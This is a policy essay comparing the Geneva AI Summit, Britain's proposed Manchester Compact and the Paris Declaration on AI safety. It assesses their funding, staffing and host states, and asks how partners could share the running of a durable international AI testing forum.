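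In the second half of 2026, Switzerland settled its plans for an AI summit, Britain proposed an international agreement, and nine governments signed a declaration with nine companies in Paris.

| | Geneva AI Summit | Manchester Compact | Paris Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | A two-day summit, 21–22 June 2027 | An agreement Britain wants to reach during its 2027 G20 presidency | Commitments signed on 9 November 2026 |
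| Legal body | None announced | None announced | None |
| Entry for delegates | Nothing beyond the summit | No new entry terms | No provision |
| Premises | A conference centre, for the event | None announced | None |
| Staff | Swiss federal departments and a special delegate | Britain's AI Security Institute | None named |
| Money | About CHF 6 million for the main event | British spending on AI testing and cyber defence | None named |

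None of them funds a standing scientific body. Switzerland is paying for a meeting, while the other two offer principles and some technical cooperation.

In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises partnerships and initiatives with a lasting impact. Sponsors may contribute but are to have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome. The main event will cost roughly what Brookings thought a standing body would need for a year, so Switzerland can afford that sum. Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025) reports that the government has approved CHF 269 million to strengthen Geneva as a centre of international cooperation.

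Fabiola Gianotti is a promising choice of delegate because she ran CERN when it took in the Open Quantum Institute, so she knows how an established organisation can host a new one. Participants in a Zurich roundtable wanted the summit to produce "concrete tools that remain useful" afterwards, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). But somebody would have to maintain those tools, and the summit will have another host in 2028.

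Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to rest on four guardrails, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

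The AI Security Institute is due to publish new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That would be a scientific contribution, but the institute would still belong to the British government. The latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement sets none of it aside for an international body.

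The G20 has no permanent secretariat and changes its presidency every year. Under the American presidency it produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which emphasises productivity and industrial growth. Burnham wants to put control of AI at the top of the agenda, and the next host could change the focus again. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

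The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) is more specific about joint work. Signatories promise a common framework for testing the most advanced models, clear responsibility for developers, and better systems for sharing warnings and reporting incidents. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools. The repository could be the start of a forum if the signatories paid people to check what goes into it and compare the results. They have not yet named anyone to run it, though they see a role for the network of testing institutes in making methods and results comparable.

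Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although the American and Chinese governments did not. A group of smaller powers can therefore at least get promises from leading American companies without the American government.

### Trusted hosts and powerful hosts

Access is harder for a host to supply than promises, though. Switzerland can offer a laboratory a respected meeting place, but it has little power to make the laboratory open its newest model to inspectors. ICT4Peace's contributors themselves said that Switzerland's advantage is trusted convening, not scale. Middle powers are badly placed to insist on testing a model when they can lose access to it overnight. The Trump administration reminded them of this weakness in June 2026, when it cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable. Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI.

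The United States and China could each make demands of their own developers, but scientists from the other bloc would distrust either as a host. The US refusal to admit Arafat to speak at the UN shows that such distrust is justified even when the host has signed a treaty.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Britain has a strong testing institute, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to Burnham in late November. Its close alliance with the United States limits how neutral it can look to China. But China backed both full editions of the British-commissioned safety report, so such an alliance does not disqualify a host.

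The leverage a host needs depends on the forum's work. Reviewing published research or agreeing on priorities requires little more than trust and money, which small states can supply. A joint testing body also needs models and computing power, which a small host would have trouble obtaining on its own.

Several states could divide the roles. One could provide the legal seat and admit delegates, another could supply testing staff and access to laboratories, and a wider group could provide the money. Then the state with the most influence over companies need not control the guest list or the text. The Group of Scientific Experts also worked without a single host.

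But dividing the roles can also make a forum more fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three partners independently has a 90% chance of staying for ten years. If the forum needs all three, its chance of surviving is 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them could keep it running alone, the chance is 99.9%. Real forums will fall between these cases, since a second country can easily provide a meeting room but may not be able to replace a testing institute.

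The partners should therefore agree at the start on who would take over each role and keep copies of essential data in more than one country. They would also need a reserve to pay the secretariat during a handover, because a willing substitute may lack money, as Britain's substitute did at IIASA.
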